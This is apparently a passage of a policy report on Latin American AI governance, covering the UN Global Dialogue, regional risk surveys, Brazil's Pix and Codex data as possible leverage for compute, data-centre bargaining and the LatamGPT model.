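On 6 July 2026, ten days after the Santo Domingo summit, the UN opened its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. The United Nations' *La ONU inaugura el Diálogo Global con un llamamiento urgente* (2026) presents it as the first AI dialogue to bring every country together. Governments met with companies, academics, engineers and civil society, but the Dialogue cannot make binding rules.

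The detailed position that Latin America took to Geneva came from civil society and universities, not governments. The regional centre of Globethics, a Geneva-based ethics organisation, gathered contributions from 30 organisations through a survey, a webinar and a meeting in Santo Domingo the day before the ministers' summit. Eighteen organisations endorsed the final text, including CENIA, the Chilean centre behind LatamGPT. Aguerre is not among the people the text names.

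The signatories ask for much more than the ministers agreed to. They want a binding international instrument with a body to monitor it, and bans on lethal autonomous weapons, mass biometric surveillance and social scoring. They also propose that no country should have to weaken its protections to harmonise with a lower standard. For the region, they suggest shared computing infrastructure, and audit laboratories whose results other countries would recognise.

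These proposals are more specific than anything in the ministers' roadmap, partly because the signatories would not have to pay for them or defend them in a congress. Their endorsement is also weak evidence of what governments would accept. But the text shows that groups from Chile to Guatemala can agree on a negotiating position in a few weeks, which would be useful to a government that wanted such a position.

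Ministers and civil society have focused mostly on harms already occurring, such as disinformation and discrimination. *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks* (2026), by Ebner, Jamal and other students at the Geneva Graduate Institute, instead examines harms that would be severe, irreversible or globally disruptive. The students surveyed and interviewed experts, and compared Latin America with the African Union, which has begun to build a continental framework for AI.

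Of the Latin American respondents, 77.8% saw the absence of a regional framework as a constraint. The general survey had only 17 respondents, and the percentages suggest that the Latin American group had about nine people, so the figure probably represents seven. These are informed opinions, but there are too few to treat the percentage as a measurement. One interviewee disagreed and thought the lack of a strong framework gave countries useful flexibility.

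The experts described a regional framework as missing even though they knew ministers had been meeting since 2023. Ebner and colleagues identify the Santiago process as the most operational of the regional forums, but it relies on action plans rather than treaties. Interviewees added that none of the region's smaller alliances has enough members or political weight to pass anything like the AI Act. Just over half of the respondents rated the chance of meaningful convergence on AI standards within two or three years at two out of five.

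The interviewees' worries were partly specific to the region. One feared that armed groups would use AI, and another thought people underrated its potential to help criminals develop new illicit drugs. Both problems can cross borders, so a country that dealt with them alone would remain exposed to threats from neighbouring countries. Yet Levy Daniel noted that the 2024 roadmap did not address AI safety, and none of the five areas in its successor is devoted to the subject.

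Across the whole survey, experts thought countries could most easily cooperate on training, reporting incidents and agreeing on a common vocabulary for risks, and that sharing details of advanced models or access to compute was least feasible. Ebner and colleagues therefore recommend starting with voluntary measures. The disinformation group from Santo Domingo could be a modest test of this approach. If its members record incidents in the same way across countries, governments could extend that method to more dangerous uses of AI.

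The respondents did not agree on which institution should run a larger scheme. Most chose either CEPAL, the UN's economic commission for the region, or Mercosur, the South American trade bloc. CEPAL can bring governments together and provide research, but it cannot make laws for them. Mercosur can adopt common rules if its members agree.

In November 2026, Spain hosted a ministerial meeting of Ibero-American countries that launched an alliance on AI. Its aims include strengthening the region's digital, cultural and linguistic sovereignty; Lecumberry had found the word "sovereignty" missing in Santo Domingo. Diario Libre's *Iberoamérica lanza su primera Alianza de IA para reforzar su soberanía digital* (2026) reports that Argentina and Paraguay, both founding members of Mercosur, dissociated themselves from the alliance and its declaration. Both had taken part in the Cartagena summit two years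 earlier under the same presidents, so a change of government cannot explain the difference.

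## Brazil's Pix payments and the bargaining power of real data

Brazil's central bank launched Pix, an instant payment system, in November 2020. Aguerre has used Pix to argue that Latin America already holds large amounts of real data about everyday economic life that it could use as leverage in negotiations over AI.

To pay with Pix, a customer scans a QR code in a banking app or enters the recipient's key, such as a phone number. A central directory matches the key to an account, and the money arrives within seconds at any hour. If the customer and recipient use different banks, the payment passes through a settlement system run by the central bank. The central bank also writes the rules and can fine or exclude institutions that break them. Pix is therefore digital public infrastructure, a term for shared digital systems, such as payments or identity, that are run by or for the public.

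Banco Central do Brasil's *Relatório de Gestão do Pix* (2025) counts almost 80 billion transactions in 2025, worth more than R$35 trillion. That December, 148 million people, roughly seven in ten Brazilians, sent or received a payment. Most payments are small, with a median of R$36. Payments from people to businesses grew from 6% of transactions in 2020 to 43% in 2025. Use is still rising. Diario de Pernambuco's *Pix bate recorde diário, com 330,5 milhões de transações registradas na sexta* (2026) reports a daily record of 330.5 million transactions on 4 December 2026, up from the previous record of 319.7 million four weeks earlier.

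### Data drought or data deluge

In November 2025 Aguerre, Malcolm Campbell-Verduyn, Marc Lenglet and Edemilson Paraná published the article *Synthetic Dreams, Real Frictions* on the website Bot Populi. They reject the idea that the Global South suffers from a "data drought" that synthetic data could relieve. Synthetic data is data that a model generates to reproduce the patterns of original data. For example, a bank might train a model on its customers' loan histories and have it produce invented customers who repay and default at similar rates.

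The four authors argue that Brazil has the opposite problem. They describe a "data deluge" from Pix of over 6 billion transactions a month in 2024, or about 200 million a day, which the central bank has struggled to analyse. The bank's own total for 2024 averages 5.3 billion a month, so their figure fits late 2024 better than the full year. They also write that Pix carried three quarters of Brazil's daily financial transactions. That looks too high, since Monitor do Mercado, using central bank data, puts Pix at 54.7% of payment transactions in the second half of 2025. Neither correction weakens the claim that Brazil has plenty of payment data.

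In 2024 they also interviewed central bank staff and financial regulators elsewhere in Latin America. The regulators said that a shortage of staff, particularly of machine-learning expertise, held them back far more than any lack of data. At Brazil's central bank, waves of retirement and disputes over working conditions had reduced the number of experts. One Pix official said that the improvements needed in prediction were "already being addressed through real data".

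The authors draw on their own academic study but do not say how many people they interviewed or how they chose them, so it is hard to know whether the regulators outside Brazil were typical. The Brazilian part has some outside support. In a December 2025 presentation to the forum of Pix participants, Banco Central do Brasil (2025) listed international Pix and the use of Pix as loan collateral among projects that depended on the bank having resources available. Resources could mean money as well as people, but either way the bank had planned more than it had the capacity to do.

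Aguerre and her co-authors link the shortage to weaknesses in cybersecurity and fraud detection. The central bank reports that no attack on its own systems has succeeded, but that criminals increasingly attack the institutions connected to Pix and use Pix to move stolen money. If so, the missing experts are needed at least as much to supervise banks and payment firms as to analyse transactions.

A payment system can't show that a whole region has enough data. Payment records would not fill the gaps that led to the local census in Maré, for instance. The article includes the caveat that some sectors may need synthetic data. CENIA used synthetic datasets to fill gaps in the information available for LatamGPT, according to IntelliNews' *Chile launches Latam-GPT in push for regional AI sovereignty*.

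Aguerre and her co-authors have more trouble with privacy, which gives banks a reason to use synthetic records even when they have plenty of real ones. *Evaluating utility in synthetic banking microdata applications* uses records from the Central Bank of Paraguay to generate artificial ones, because bank secrecy laws severely restrict access to the originals. In *Governing Synthetic Data in the Financial Sector*, Spears, Hansen and colleagues describe regulators and firms backing synthetic data as an answer to both privacy limits and scarcity. Aguerre and her co-authors reply that supposedly anonymous data can still expose people, and that synthetic records usually carry over the biases of the originals. Both risks are real, but an outside researcher in Paraguay may have to choose between synthetic records and none at all, however much real data exists.

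### What Aguerre proposed in Córdoba

On 5 November 2025 Aguerre spoke on a panel about digital sovereignty at the regional internet governance forum in Córdoba, Argentina. According to the rapporteur's summary, LACIGF's *Geopolítica de la infraestructura digital* (2025), she said that looking only at the state is too narrow a view of the problem. She identified compute, the processing capacity needed to train and run AI systems, as the main bottleneck. Latin America lacks compute but can generate valuable data, and her examples were Pix and the Brazilian judicial database Codex, neither of which depends on synthetic data.

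Codex belongs to Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees most of the country's courts. Codex gathers the text of court documents and structured information about each case. In a course outline, CNJ (2024) describes it as one source for a larger "data lake", a store for data in many formats. According to the outline, the data lake will hold more than 315 million cases and can supply data for building AI models. Brazil can collect case data on this scale because its courts have largely given up paper. Polacchini, Sidersky and Maeji (2025), in *Programa Justiça 4.0*, report that 99% of new cases are electronic.

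The summary then describes a proposal for the region to use its real data as leverage in negotiations with those who control the physical infrastructure. The idea is probably Aguerre's, since the rapporteur placed it under her part of the discussion, but the impersonal wording ("se propuso", "it was proposed") leaves some doubt. The rapporteur does name her as favouring polycentric governance and regional cooperation, both formal and informal, as a way to gain bargaining power. She preferred this to isolation or digital protectionism.

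Her emphasis on compute seems to conflict with the article, in which she and her co-authors found that people and organisation were scarcer than data or technology. Both claims can be true if they concern different tasks. A central bank that has the analysts can look for fraud in payment records with fairly modest computers, but training a large language model takes thousands of specialised chips, however good the staff are.

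### Whether the owners of compute need this data

Different companies control different parts of the compute supply. At the Córdoba panel, José Rojas of the Peruvian firm Quantvia Legal said that companies such as Nvidia control more than 85% of the world market for GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. Rodolfo Avelino of the Brazilian business school Insper said that five American companies hold 72% of cloud infrastructure. A chipmaker has little use for Brazilian payment records. A cloud company mostly wants customers, so it may be more interested in a government's budget than in the government's data. The offer would appeal most to a company like Google, which both owns data centres and trains models.

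Even Google might not want much from Pix. Records of who paid whom, when and how much can help a bank detect fraud or judge a borrower, but they are almost useless for training a language model. Codex looks more attractive because its petitions and rulings are long, careful texts in Portuguese about real disputes.

General-purpose models seem to be less accurate about Latin America than about Europe. *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* (2026) tested models on questions about local culture. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini scored 88.0 on questions in Spanish about Spain and 81.5 on those about Latin America. For Mistral-large, a French model, the gap was only about two points. PatagonIA, a model specialised in Chilean Spanish, did no better than GPT-4.1-mini. These models are well behind today's best, and results on questions drawn from a public database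 are weak evidence of what a model might learn from court files. Still, foreign developers reached these scores without making a deal with any Latin American government, which suggests that regional data is useful to them but not worth a high price.

### What Brazil could lawfully trade or withhold

Brazil's government could not simply hand over Pix records, because bank secrecy and data protection laws restrict their disclosure and no single body holds all the records. Banco Central do Brasil explains in its annual report on the settlement system that the system handles only payments between different institutions, so a transfer between two customers of the same bank never passes through it.

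The government could not keep all the data to itself either. Under Brazil's open finance rules, customers can agree to share their Pix history with outside lenders, as Innovations for Poverty Action's *From Fragmentation to Inclusion* describes. A lender can build up a large collection this way, leaving the central bank with nothing to bargain with. The bank also publishes some data itself. Banco Central do Brasil's *Estatísticas de pagamentos por atividade econômica (EPAE)* (2025) presents more than 500 monthly payment flows between sectors of the economy. These figures are useful to economists and show that the bank can analyse some of its data despite the staff shortage, but nobody will trade compute for data that is already public.

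Court records are harder to bargain with because many are already public. Brazilian proceedings are open unless the law or a judge restricts access, so companies can collect rulings from court websites. The CNJ controls only access to the whole collection in a consistent format, which it could refuse or make conditional. The files also contain the names, health details and family troubles of people who never agreed to have this information used to train an AI model. The council's Resolution 615/2025 deals with AI in the courts and, according to Monteiro and Lins in *Governança algorítmica no Judiciário*, rests on the principles of the data protection law. But a rule about how judges may use AI does not give permission to exchange case files for computing time.

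A lawful bargain would probably involve controlled access. A company could bring its model to a secure facility, train or test it there and leave without the records. The government could instead offer a synthetic version, like the one the researchers in Paraguay made, although this would be odd given that the argument starts from the value of real data. In both cases the government could not take back the improved model or synthetic dataset, so Brazil would need to receive the compute in advance or in stages.

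Rojas warned the panel of a "jurisdictional pincer", in which data stored locally remains subject to American or Chinese laws that can require access on national security grounds. A government that moved its court records onto an American company's cloud in return for cheap computing capacity could end up with less control over those records.

Someone would also have to value the data, remove identities, draft the terms and check that the company kept to them. The 2024 interviews suggest that the central bank is short of people with the skills to do this. The rapporteur lists human capital among the region's strategic advantages, which is hard to reconcile with what regulators told Aguerre and her co-authors. An institution that cannot fully use its own data is likely to accept too little for it. One remedy would be to ask for training and shared research posts as well as compute, but a negotiator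 would have to know enough to ask for the right ones.

### Whether countries would bargain together

Brazil has no obvious reason to share what it gained from Pix and Codex, since both are Brazilian. Nogales (2026), in *Chile lidera por cuarta vez el Índice Latinoamericano de IA*, reports that Chile leads the regional AI index for the fourth time but has only 2.1% of the region's GPUs. Chile could contribute researchers and well-regarded institutions to a joint offer, and its Spanish-speaking neighbours could contribute text that Brazil does not have. This offer would be more varied and harder to replace than Brazil's alone, but each country's privacy law would still govern its records, and the governments would need to agree on how to divide the compute.

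Cross-border payments are a small test of cooperation. Aguerre and her co-authors quote Otávio Damaso of Brazil's central bank on connecting payment systems: "When parties are interested, there are no technical issues." They add that Uruguay began accepting Pix from Brazilian visitors in 2025. In the cross-border schemes the central bank describes, private firms do most of the connecting. Pix itself handles only domestic payments, so the visitor pays a Brazilian institution in reais through Pix, and that institution later sends the money abroad by ordinary means. This is the kind of informal cooperation Aguerre favours, and it works without a treaty, but it does not pool the countries' data or give them a common negotiator.

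Governments often compete for data centres. *Data centres or data colonies* (Ardissom de Souza, 2025) contrasts Chile, where a court made Google reconsider a project's water use, with Mexico, which has sped up construction without equivalent environmental safeguards. In September 2025 Brazil announced tax incentives for data centres under its REDATA scheme. A company that finds one country's conditions too strict can look to another, and the same could happen with data if one government offered its records on easier terms.

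### Other routes to digital sovereignty

Ardissom de Souza, a researcher at the Mexican centre CIDE, looks to physical resources for bargaining power. Governments control the building permits, water rights and grid connections that companies need to run data centres. In February 2024 a Chilean environmental court partly reversed the approval of Google's $200 million project in Santiago and ordered a new assessment that took climate change into account. That September Google said it would start again with an air-cooled design. A Latin American institution had changed what a large technology company did, and there is no comparable example yet for the argument that data gives countries bargaining power.

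However, the court changed how Google would cool its machines and did not obtain any computing time for Chile. Ardissom de Souza wants governments to set demands in advance, including technology transfer and training for public employees, and to use their position as customers. A public cloud contract could guarantee that the state can move its data to another provider without a fee, as European law will require from January 2027. Governments could start writing such clauses now without trading anyone's personal records, but they would still face competition from neighbours with looser conditions.

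Avelino and Alcides Peron, a sociologist at the Brazilian university Unicamp, argued in Córdoba that laws are not enough and that governments should invest in science and technology at local universities. This would directly address the shortage of people, but it would take years, and graduates can leave for better-paid jobs abroad. Peron also proposed sovereignty "from below", modelled on food sovereignty, in which communities run their own systems, and cited autonomous networks in the Amazon. Such networks give people more control over their connections but do not supply the capacity to train a large model. They fit Aguerre's view that sovereignty is not only a matter for states.

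Gerardo Martínez, of Mexico's telecommunications regulator, wanted countries to align their technical standards for cybersecurity and cross-border data before they tried to form political blocs, because laws go out of date quickly and isolated ones may not work together. He asked whether the region could run its own code if the global powers disappeared. Common standards would make it easier to assemble a joint offer of data, but the region would still need machines to run its code. Pix also suggests that technical coordination benefits from legal force. Brazil's central bank defined a common standard for Pix and used its powers over banks to make them follow it, and no regional body has such powers.

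LatamGPT is the most concrete attempt to build a model in the region. CENIA presented it on 10 February 2026. Convergencia Latina's *How Latam-GPT was built, the LLM made by and for Latin America* (2026) explains that CENIA released it as a base that developers can adapt. It is built on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, which Meta published in 2024. The Chilean-led team trained it further on 300 billion tokens, or fragments of text, in Spanish, Portuguese and English, compared with about 15 trillion for Meta's original. Because the model's size did not change, the regional training took roughly 2% as much computation as Meta's.

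IntelliNews puts the cost of Latam-GPT at $550,000, paid by CENIA and the development bank CAF. The team did the first training on Amazon's cloud. Building on Llama made sense on so small a budget, but it meant that an American company supplied the initial design and nearly all the computation. Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* raises further doubts about whether funding will last, researchers will stay and developers will switch to the model.

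CENIA plans to train later versions on a $4.5 million supercomputer at the University of Tarapacá in Arica, northern Chile. The supercomputer was due to start work in the first half of 2026. Cooperativa's *Congreso Futuro* (2026), broadcast on 6 December, still described the university's computing centre as a project to be installed.
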